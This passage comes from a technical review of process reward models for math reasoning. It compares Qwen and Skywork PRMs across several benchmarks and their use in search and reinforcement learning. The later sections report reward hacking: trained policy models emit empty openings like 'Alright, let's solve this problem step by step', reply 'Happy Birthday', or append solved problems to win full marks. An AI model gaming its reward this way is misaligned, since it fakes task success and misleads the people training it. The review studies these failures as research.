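A tie under one scoring rule can therefore be a 14-point lead under another. False alarms tend to cluster in the same solutions, so the actual scores would probably be higher, but Qwen's PRM would very likely still lead. *Hard2Verify* scores the same solutions by more than one rule, which allows a direct check. Qwen's 7B PRM leads Skywork's by 24 points at finding the first error, but by only 8 points when each step is scored separately.

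Problem difficulty is also a factor. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, and the gap between the two PRMs is 24 points on the MATH portion of *ProcessBench*. Most of the 31-point average gap comes from the olympiad-level sets, which have no counterpart in *PRMBench*.

Inserted errors may also be easier for Skywork's PRM to detect than natural ones. A natural error was plausible enough for a model to write while solving the problem. GPT-4o's edits interrupt a solution that was going well, and a checker might detect the break in style or direction without evaluating the mathematics. The volunteers checked that the edits were plausible, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Scoring the two PRMs on inserted and natural errors in solutions to the same problems would show how large the effect is, but nobody seems to have done this.

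Overlap with training data is another possible cause. PRM800K may contain the original versions of many *PRMBench* solutions, with every step marked correct, so a PRM trained on it may have been trained on those versions. Skywork's training data could also include these solutions, since the company had used PRM800K for an earlier model. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen's released 7B PRM was trained on the team's own solutions. Li and colleagues write that it uses PRM800K, but they seem to have confused it with a separate model that Qwen trained on that dataset.

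Two results suggest that overlap is not the main reason. A Llemma-based PRM trained on PRM800K scores only 52.0, so training on the originals doesn't guarantee a good score. Song and colleagues built similar physics, chemistry and biology tests from other material, and the two PRMs are almost as close on those.

| Subject | Skywork PRM, 7B | Qwen PRM, 7B | Qwen PRM, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 65.2 | 66.9 | 71.1 |
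| Chemistry | 64.3 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| Biology | 67.4 | 65.8 | 73.7 |

Neither company has disclosed training its PRMs specifically for these sciences, but both 7B models do about as well in them as in mathematics.

### A second score of 36.2

The *PRMBench* paper also gives a much lower score for Skywork's 7B PRM, 36.2 instead of 65.1, in the table that compares accuracy on right and wrong steps. There, the model accepts only 30.1% of the right steps. The 1.5B model also has two scores, 31.7 and 61.1. The lower scores probably come from an earlier run, because they appear in lists that leave out Qwen's PRMs, while the higher ones appear in lists that include them. In the appendix, the table on redundant steps has the higher Skywork results, and the table on circular reasoning has the lower ones.

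The two runs probably used different thresholds. Skywork's PRMs output a number for each step, and whoever runs the evaluation has to choose the value below which a step counts as wrong. Raising that threshold makes a checker flag more steps, both correct and incorrect, and this is how the two runs differ.

| Run | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score | 30.1% | 79.7% | 36.2 |
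| Higher score | 88.5% | 42.7% | 65.1 |

But a change of threshold alone would be a strange explanation for the difference between the two runs. In the higher run, the PRM accepted 88.5% of the right steps and 57.3% of the wrong ones. In the lower run, it rejected 66% of those right steps and 65% of those wrong ones. Rejecting two thirds of the accepted steps at random would have had about the same effect. If only the threshold had moved, the scores between the old and new thresholds would not distinguish right steps from wrong ones.

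This is possible, since a PRM may separate steps well only at the low end of its scale. A mistake in the first run, such as splitting the steps differently or reading the scores at the wrong place, would explain the 29-point difference equally well. Song and colleagues write that they used "the specified threshold of each model", but the published results don't show what changed between the runs.

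The threshold matters much less on *ProcessBench*, where choosing the best one for each set raises the average score of Skywork's 7B PRM by less than two points. The model's low score there can't be due to a poor choice of threshold, but an error in how the team split the text or read the scores could still have affected it.

### PRMBench scores and Best-of-8

Song and colleagues compared their step-level scores with Best-of-8 results. For Best-of-8, they took solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview and ranked them by the product of the step scores. The main comparison covers seven PRMs on MATH and OlympiadBench.

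| PRM | Best-of-8, average | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 7B | 75.1 | 65.1 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 74.3 | 47.0 |
| MATHMinos, 7B | 73.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen, 7B | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| RLHFlow, 8B | 73.0 | 54.2 |
| Llemma, trained on PRM800K | 72.8 | 52.0 |
| ReasonEval, 7B | 72.7 | 60.1 |

Song and colleagues measured agreement between the two tests with Somers' D, a rank correlation that compares models in pairs. It is 1 if every pair ranks in the same order on both tests and −1 if every pair ranks in the opposite order. The result was −0.05, which they take as evidence that PRMs can be good at picking right answers and bad at finding wrong steps.

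Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the two tests rank ten of them in the same order and eleven in the opposite order, so the −0.05 comes from a difference of one pair. Without Math-Shepherd, which is last on *PRMBench* but second in Best-of-8, the correlation would be 0.20. In the appendix, with 13 PRMs and four test sets, it is 0.28. The evidence is consistent with a weak positive relationship or none, and it doesn't show that better step checkers choose worse answers.

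The scores also vary much more on *PRMBench*. Across the seven PRMs compared, the standard deviation is 6.40 points on *PRMBench* and 0.81 for Best-of-8. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their test distinguishes models better. A spread of 0.81 is indeed hard to tell from chance, because drawing new solutions can shift a Best-of-8 result by as much. But a wide spread is useful only if it reflects ability, and one unexplained change of setup moved both Skywork PRMs by 29 points on *PRMBench*, more than four times the standard deviation across the seven PRMs.

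The majority-vote baseline in this comparison looks oddly low. It averages 56.1, while even the worst PRM reaches 72.7. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen's mathematics models, most PRMs failed to beat majority vote. The baseline may be low here because the program counted differently written versions of the same answer as different votes, which would not change the order of the PRMs.

### Errors in planning and errors in conclusions

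*Socratic-PRMBench* sorts errors by the kind of reasoning in which they occur. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model to label each of its steps as one of six patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts, making a deduction or combining earlier results. The model solved problems from GSM8K, Omni-MATH, OlympiadBench and MathBench, and they kept a solution only if its answer was right and GPT-4o approved every step. GPT-4o then inserted one of 20 types of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.7% of the altered solutions, which left 2,995. On a tenth of the data, people agreed with Gemini's decisions 93.3% of the time.

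Qwen's 7B PRM scored 68.0 on the measure used in *PRMBench*, compared with 64.4 for Math-Shepherd's PRM. All five general models scored higher, from 70.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 75.7 for its o3-mini. Skywork's 7B PRM had the lowest score, 43.6. It flagged 93.0% of the wrong steps but accepted only 22.7% of the right ones.

Those two rates resemble those from the lower-scoring Skywork run on *PRMBench*, and Li and colleagues tested the PRMs with Song and colleagues' software. If the software still had the settings from that run, the 43.6 figure is much too low, so the 24-point gap to Qwen's PRM is weak support for the *ProcessBench* ranking. The test also isn't fully independent of Qwen, because a Qwen model wrote the original solutions and several of the researchers work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab.

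Qwen's own PRM does well on errors in combining earlier results, scoring 86.9 on conclusions that don't follow and 85.2 on contradictions. It does badly on errors made while restating a problem or planning a solution. For instance, it scores 55.8 when a step restates the problem inconsistently and 51.6 when a plan contains unnecessary parts. Like o3-mini, it tends to flag errors later than they occur, while Math-Shepherd's PRM flags them too early.

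Li and colleagues suggest that PRM training data contains too many deductions and too few examples of planning. Qwen's consensus filter may also contribute, since it tends to drop solutions where a continuation recovers from a mistake. Mistakes in restatements and plans usually come early, at steps 1.5 and 3 on average, which leaves plenty of room to recover. The filter therefore keeps more solutions with mistakes in the final steps, where there is little room to recover. Comparing the positions of errors before and after filtering would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report those positions.

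### Recent olympiads and frontier models

*Hard2Verify* is closer to the conditions in which people would now want to use a step checker. Pandit and colleagues took its problems from very recent olympiads and tested three tasks: judging each step, judging whether the whole solution is correct, and finding the first error. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* lists the following F1 scores for the PRMs.

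| PRM | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 7B | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, 7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen, 72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

Qwen's 7B PRM beats Skywork's on this test, as it did on *ProcessBench*. This is the best outside evidence that Qwen's PRM is better at finding errors, because this time the errors are natural, the solutions come from other companies' models, and Qwen had no part in building the test. But both PRMs are much worse at finding the first error here than on *ProcessBench*. Qwen's score falls by over half and Skywork's by four fifths.

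The 72B PRM is better than the 7B PRM at judging whole solutions and finding first errors, but worse at judging each step. Judging each step includes scoring the steps after a mistake. Qwen had removed those steps from its training data, so neither PRM had learned to score them.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models also write attempts that they later abandon, which raises a different problem for PRMs trained on short, tidy solutions. Developers have begun to train PRMs, such as ReasonFlux-PRM (2025), for long chains of thought that include such attempts.

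Gan and colleagues' Best-of-N test of six policy models illustrates the problem. For five of them, choosing answers with a PRM trained only on human step labels was better than taking a single answer. For the sixth, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, the same PRM lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%. Qwen's 7B PRM instead raised it to 61.0%, a model trained only on final answers to 62.4%, and Gan and colleagues' own PRM, which can recognize a repair, to 63.3%.

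Human labels in PRM800K mostly stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them gets few examples of solutions that go wrong and then recover. This may be why it failed on the reasoning model's solutions. Gan and colleagues report a similar gap in public training data, which contained so few steps after an error that they had to build their own test. They used Qwen3-32B to judge about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps. Their PRM generally gave higher repair scores to steps that Qwen3-32B labelled as real repairs, though this shows agreement with another model, not with people.

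### Checkers that write before they judge

The PRMs from Qwen and Skywork read a solution once and output a number for each step. Generative PRMs, such as R-PRM, GenPRM and ThinkPRM (all from 2025), write an analysis of a step before judging it. A general model prompted as a critic does the same, but generative PRMs are trained for the task.

GenPRM learned from only 23,000 examples based on MATH problems. Its developers labelled each step by its relative progress towards a solution and used code to verify the written analyses. With extra computation for each check, its 7B version outscored Qwen's 72B PRM on *ProcessBench*, and its 1.5B version outscored GPT-4o. Written analysis can therefore make up for a much smaller model and far less training data.

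Generative PRMs are slower than single-pass PRMs. A single-pass PRM scores a ten-step solution by reading it once, while a generative PRM that analyses each step separately and votes over eight analyses per step writes 80 analyses. The smaller model offsets only part of this extra computation, and Best-of-64 requires scoring 64 solutions instead of one.

This may be one reason Qwen's PRMs have stayed in use. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) still calls Qwen's 7B PRM state of the art and uses it as the main baseline, with ThinkPRM as the leading generative one. Gan and colleagues also compared their PRM with Qwen's in September 2026. Skywork's PRM now appears mostly as an older comparison in benchmark tables.

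### ProcessBench near its ceiling

| Checker | How it works | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | general model, reasons first | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B | general model, reasons first | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general model, reasons first | 83.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | single pass | 78.3 |
| ActPRM-X | single pass, trained further from Qwen's 7B PRM | 76.0 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | single pass | 73.5 |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM, 4B | single pass | 65.8 |
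| Skywork PRM, 7B | single pass | 42.1 |

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* gives the four scores used to calculate ActPRM-X's average. ActPRM-X scores only 0.3 points higher than Qwen's 7B PRM on GSM8K and 1.0 higher on Omni-MATH, but 4.4 higher on MATH and 4.5 higher on OlympiadBench.

*ProcessBench* still separates single-pass PRMs well, with 36 points between Skywork's 7B model and Qwen's 72B one. It is much less useful for comparing general models. The three in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and o1-mini already scored above 82 on every set. General models have improved a lot since then, so the best ones of late 2026 would probably score close together near the top.

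Differences on Omni-MATH would be hard to interpret because the test includes only 241 correct solutions from it. A checker that passes 90% of them has a standard error of about two points on the half of the score that measures accuracy on correct solutions. The labels also limit what the scores can show, because the annotators often disagreed about which step contained the first error.

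## Step scores in search and reinforcement learning

Qwen's 7B PRM finds far more errors than Skywork's, which should make it better at guiding a search and at supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, where training makes highly rewarded steps more likely. Its advantage in search has been small, however, and in one reinforcement learning experiment a policy model learned to get the maximum score from it without solving any problems.

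### Choosing among eight next steps

Zhang and colleagues report a test of search in an appendix. A general-purpose policy model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated eight candidates for the next step, the PRM scored them, and the search continued from the best one without ever returning to a rejected step. For comparison, Qwen's 72B ORM selected from eight complete solutions, which requires generating about as much text.

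The first column of the table averages all seven test sets. The second leaves out MMLU STEM, the set of multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Seven sets | Without MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| Search with Skywork's PRM, 7B | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Search with Qwen's PRM, 7B | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Search with Qwen's PRM, 72B | 66.6 | 65.1 |
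| Qwen's ORM, 72B, choosing among eight solutions | 66.5 | 65.0 |

Qwen's 7B PRM leads Skywork's only because of MMLU STEM, where it scored 69.6 and Skywork's scored 60.1. On the other six sets, the two PRMs match each other and majority vote, although they are 31 points apart on *ProcessBench*. Qwen's two PRMs are only five points apart on *ProcessBench*, but the larger one leads by three points in search. In this comparison, a PRM's ability to find errors was a poor predictor of how much it helped search.

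Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the modest results. First, the candidate with the highest score may still be wrong, and a search that can't go back has to continue from it. Second, a correct step doesn't always lead towards the answer. Suppose the policy model has worked out that 12 of the 40 pupils in the bus problem cycle. One candidate for the next step is a repeat of that fact, and another is that 28 pupils do not cycle. Both are correct, so a good PRM scores both close to 1. A value model would score the second higher, because that step makes the usual mistake less likely. Zhang and colleagues concede that value models are "particularly well-suited" to search, and suggest combining the two kinds of score.

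### Progress instead of correctness

Three months before Qwen's paper, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had already argued that correctness is the wrong thing to reward. Search and training aim at a right final answer, and on the way there a model may need to write steps that are trivial, repetitive or even wrong. A step reward should therefore measure progress, which they define as the change in the chance of success. If *Q* is the chance of reaching the right answer after a given step, the progress made by step *t* is

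$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

Sampled continuations estimate *Q* directly, so it doesn't matter here that they don't measure correctness. In the bus problem, the success rates of 0.75, 0.25, 0.125 and 0 give a progress of −0.5 for step 2, which is the faulty step, and only −0.125 for each of steps 3 and 4.

Progress also matters when a search has to drop some of its partial solutions. Suppose a new step lowers one partial solution's chance of success from 60% to 55%, and another step raises a second solution's chance from 30% to 50%. A search that ranks by the chance of success keeps the first and drops the second. Setlur and colleagues rank by the chance of success plus a multiple of the progress. If that multiple is 1, the first scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, so the search keeps the second instead.

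They measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover. In reinforcement learning, the policy model's own progress would add nothing, because standard algorithms already compute it from the final outcome. The prover also has to be of middling strength. A weak one fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so neither shows much change. One kind of prover takes the best of *K* attempts by the policy model, which succeeds with probability

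$$1-(1-Q)^K$$

If a step raises the policy model's chance of solving the problem from 10% to 30%, the chance for a prover with four attempts rises from 34% to 76%. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to nearly 100%, so the step shows almost no progress.

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, retrained on MATH. Search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than letting an ORM choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as efficient. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by over 6% compared with an ORM alone and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. They knew of no earlier success in training a policy model on a PRM's step scores. In search, the 27B policy model gained more from the weaker 9B prover than from serving as its own prover.

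These results are two years old and come from models that were small for their time. More importantly, the comparisons were with ORMs and raw success rates, not with a PRM trained on human or judge labels. The results show that a raw success rate is a poor step reward, but they don't show that progress is a better reward than correctness.

The label comparison by Lee and colleagues supports the first point. Adding progress to plain success rates raised the *PRMBench* score from 38.8 to 49.6, but accuracy in choosing answers to 500 MATH problems rose only from 45.4% to 47.2%, a gain of nine problems. Labelling with progress included took 2.4 times as much generated text.

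### The same PRMs with other policy models

A PRM often has to score solutions unlike those it was trained on. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested seven PRMs on solutions by Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared Best-of-N with beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step, and with a version that runs several separate beam searches to keep the candidates varied.

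Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs transferred well. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, searches guided by either family improved clearly as the budget grew, while those guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs remained poor, sometimes scoring below majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Skywork's 7B PRM and both Qwen PRMs again did well. Gains on the harder AIME24 problems were all moderate.

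The older PRMs usually did better in Best-of-N than in search. In Best-of-N, a bad score can only affect the final choice, but in search it can also end a promising solution before the policy model finishes it.

This study gives the best evidence that error-finding helps search. Across the PRMs, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy *Y* on MATH rose with the ability to find errors, *X*, roughly as

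$$Y = 7.66\,\log X + 44.31$$

If the logarithm is natural, doubling *X* adds about five points. However, the PRMs differ in their base models as well as in how well they find errors. Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs all started from Qwen's mathematics models, and the others from Mistral or Llama. A better base model could improve both error-finding and search, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the base model may affect how well a PRM transfers.

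The difference between the two 7B PRMs was again small. Searches with Skywork's were about as accurate as searches with Qwen's and produced less text, so Liu and colleagues called Skywork's more efficient. Qwen's was better at choosing among finished solutions. Picking the solution whose last step scored highest gave 87.6% accuracy with Qwen's PRM and 84.4% with Skywork's, while a majority vote over the same solutions gave 87.6% and 86.8%, respectively. Liu and colleagues credit Qwen's use of a judge, which removed faulty steps labelled as right and so made high scores more trustworthy. Even so, Qwen's scores added at most 0.2 points to a plain vote.

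Search helped weak policy models most. On the MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 26.0% with a single answer, 39.0% with majority vote and 66.2% with the best strategy the team found. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 83.8%, 87.2% and 91.8%, and Best-of-N worked better for it than search. Gadetsky and colleagues saw the same pattern with their unsupervised PRM. The search with varied candidates gave the best results for small policy models but did worse for large ones.

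The 1B model in the paper's title scored slightly higher than Llama's 405B model on the MATH problems, 72.2% to 71.4%, but it used 512 candidates per problem while the 405B model gave one answer. On AIME24, the 1B model solved three of the 30 problems and the 405B model solved seven.

### Training a policy model on step scores

Zhang and colleagues list how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning among the questions they did not explore. Three months later, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examined why PRMs had worked for choosing answers but rarely for training.

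The standard rule in reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. A policy model can therefore increase its total reward by writing extra steps that score well, whether or not they help. Learning to raise the reward without getting better at the task is called reward hacking. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of the faulty bus solution at 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.3. If the policy model adds ten harmless remarks that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 9.3, even though the answer is still wrong.

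Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, as many teams do when they choose among solutions. If *w* is the step with the lowest reward, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

In the example, steps 1 and 2 each receive −0.8 and the later steps receive nothing, no matter how many remarks the policy model adds. Step 1 is penalized even though it is correct, as it would be if only the final answer were rewarded.

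The team trained its own PRM on the human labels of PRM800K. It averaged 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, close to Qwen's PRM trained on the same dataset. The team used its PRM to train three Qwen policy models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed at training step 25, as the policy model learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps when the team used the minimum step reward instead.

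The table gives average accuracy on five test sets. "Answer checks" means a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column shows results from combining step scores for all problems with answer checks for a tenth of them.

| Policy model | Before training | Step scores | Answer checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
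| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores did about as well as answer checks, and on the MATH problems they reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. Combining the two did best for all three models, but the 53.3 average depends heavily on one small test set, AMC-23, where the combination scored 82.5 and step scores alone scored 60.0. On the other four sets, the two average 46.0 and 45.4. Cheng and colleagues report the best version of each model saved during training, so their results don't show what happened later.

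When the step scores were the only reward, every run eventually led to reward hacking, in one case at training step 270. The policy model learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. A PRM of this kind reads from left to right, so its score for the first step can't depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this hacking unavoidable with such PRMs unless some other reward depends on the answer.

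Adding answer checks reduced the problem but didn't always prevent a collapse. In one run, the team doubled the weight of the step scores, and the policy model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check rewarded these solutions, the PRM had not learned to penalize repetition, and the run collapsed within five training steps.

### Full marks for an empty opening

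In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of AIME24, using scores from the released PRMs as the only reward. The reward was the last step's score for Skywork's 1.5B PRM and the lowest step score for Qwen's 7B PRM.

With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one problem. The policy model learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. To see how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the following year's AIME, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions had scored 0.246, so rewording removed about 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from Skywork's 7B PRM by only 0.02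 on average, so the policy model had apparently learned phrasing that the PRM happened to score highly.

With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy model answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of checking reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen's PRM, because the sentence contains no error. Even a perfect step checker would have to pass it, so better error detection wouldn't fix the problem. A progress reward would give the sentence roughly zero, since it brings the solution no closer to an answer. But rewarding the chance of success itself can fail in a similar way. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, their policy model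 learned only to rephrase the question.

Some of their other tests support the broader worry. Deleting the question lowered the scores of Qwen's PRM by just 0.07 on average, and those of Skywork's 7B PRM by 0.20. Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution had much larger effects, of 0.85 and 0.45 respectively. Qwen's PRM therefore compares the solution with the question when there is one, but still gives high scores when the question is missing.

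The training experiment is a harsh test because a 1.5B model can solve almost none of these problems. It rarely writes a correct solution for the reward to reinforce, and it can much more easily learn to write something empty or impressive-looking. The experiment shows that both PRMs can be hacked, but not how often this would happen with problems the policy model can partly solve, or with an answer check added.

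Cheng and colleagues hoped that generative PRMs, which write an analysis before they judge, would be harder to fool. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that simple versions of the idea could still be fooled. It describes a policy model that attempted the given problem and then added a different one that was already solved, and the reward model gave the whole text full marks. When part of the reward came from the average step score, the policy model kept adding steps. But a version that took the steps into account more carefully trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a higher accuracy than rewards based on known answers did.

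### A PRM that lasted longer with weaker labels

Better error-finding doesn't seem to protect against reward hacking either. Gadetsky and colleagues used Cheng and colleagues' training method to compare their unsupervised PRM with a second PRM. The second had the same base model and training solutions but also learned from PRM800K's human labels.

Training with the human-labelled PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5B model. With the unsupervised PRM, both models finished training without signs of reward hacking, even though step scores were the only reward. The 7B model then averaged 54.3 on three test sets, compared with 52.6 after training on answer checks. The 1.5B model averaged 47.3 with the unsupervised PRM, 43.2 with answer checks, and 45.8 with the human-labelled PRM at the last checkpoint before the collapse. Training a third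 policy model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed before the end with both PRMs.

Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. Their experiment supports this for one pair of PRMs, but it doesn't show that human labels make a PRM fragile, because the two PRMs also learned by different methods. One imitated labels and the other used reinforcement learning, and the team says it doesn't yet know where the robustness comes from. Cheng and colleagues' PRM used human labels from the same dataset and lasted until step 270, so something other than the labels, perhaps the base model, must have made the difference.

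Another precaution is to use step scores only at the start of training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses step rewards from a judge to train a model that edits videos with software tools. When the weight on these rewards was constant, the rewards kept rising, but task success declined after update 30. The model kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, and the model kept the careful habits it had learned early on.

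A PRM can also select training data in advance, so the policy model has no chance to adapt to the PRM's scores. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that a 7B PRM built for long reasoning traces selected better training examples than Qwen's 72B PRM. They also report an average gain of 4.5% from using the 7B PRM in reinforcement learning.

### Rule-based rewards at DeepSeek and Skywork

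DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in the same month as Qwen's PRM paper. Cheng and colleagues note that the R1 report lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. They also cite the report on the danger of reward hacking, as do Gadetsky and colleagues. R1's success made rewards based on final answers the standard that later PRM studies had to match.

Skywork took the same route with its OR1 series of reasoning models for mathematics and code, released in April 2025, five months after its PRMs. Skywork (2025) describes the training as "large-scale rule-based reinforcement learning" on 110,000 mathematics problems and 14,000 coding questions, all chosen because a program can check the answers. The model card mentions no PRM. The 32B model started from a model smaller than R1 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and it scored 79.7 on AIME24, almost the same as R1's 79.8.

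*Skywork Open Reasoner Series* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents OR1 as the successor to Skywork-o1, the series that included the PRMs. Two core contributors, He and Chaojie Wang, had worked on *Q\**, Skywork's earlier search method based on step values, so the team knew step scores well when it built OR1 with rule-based rewards. The team doesn't say whether it tried its PRMs as rewards first, so the change to rule-based rewards is weak evidence about how well the PRMs would have worked. For problems with a checkable answer, a rule takes less compute to run than a 7B PRM and gives no credit for an empty opening.
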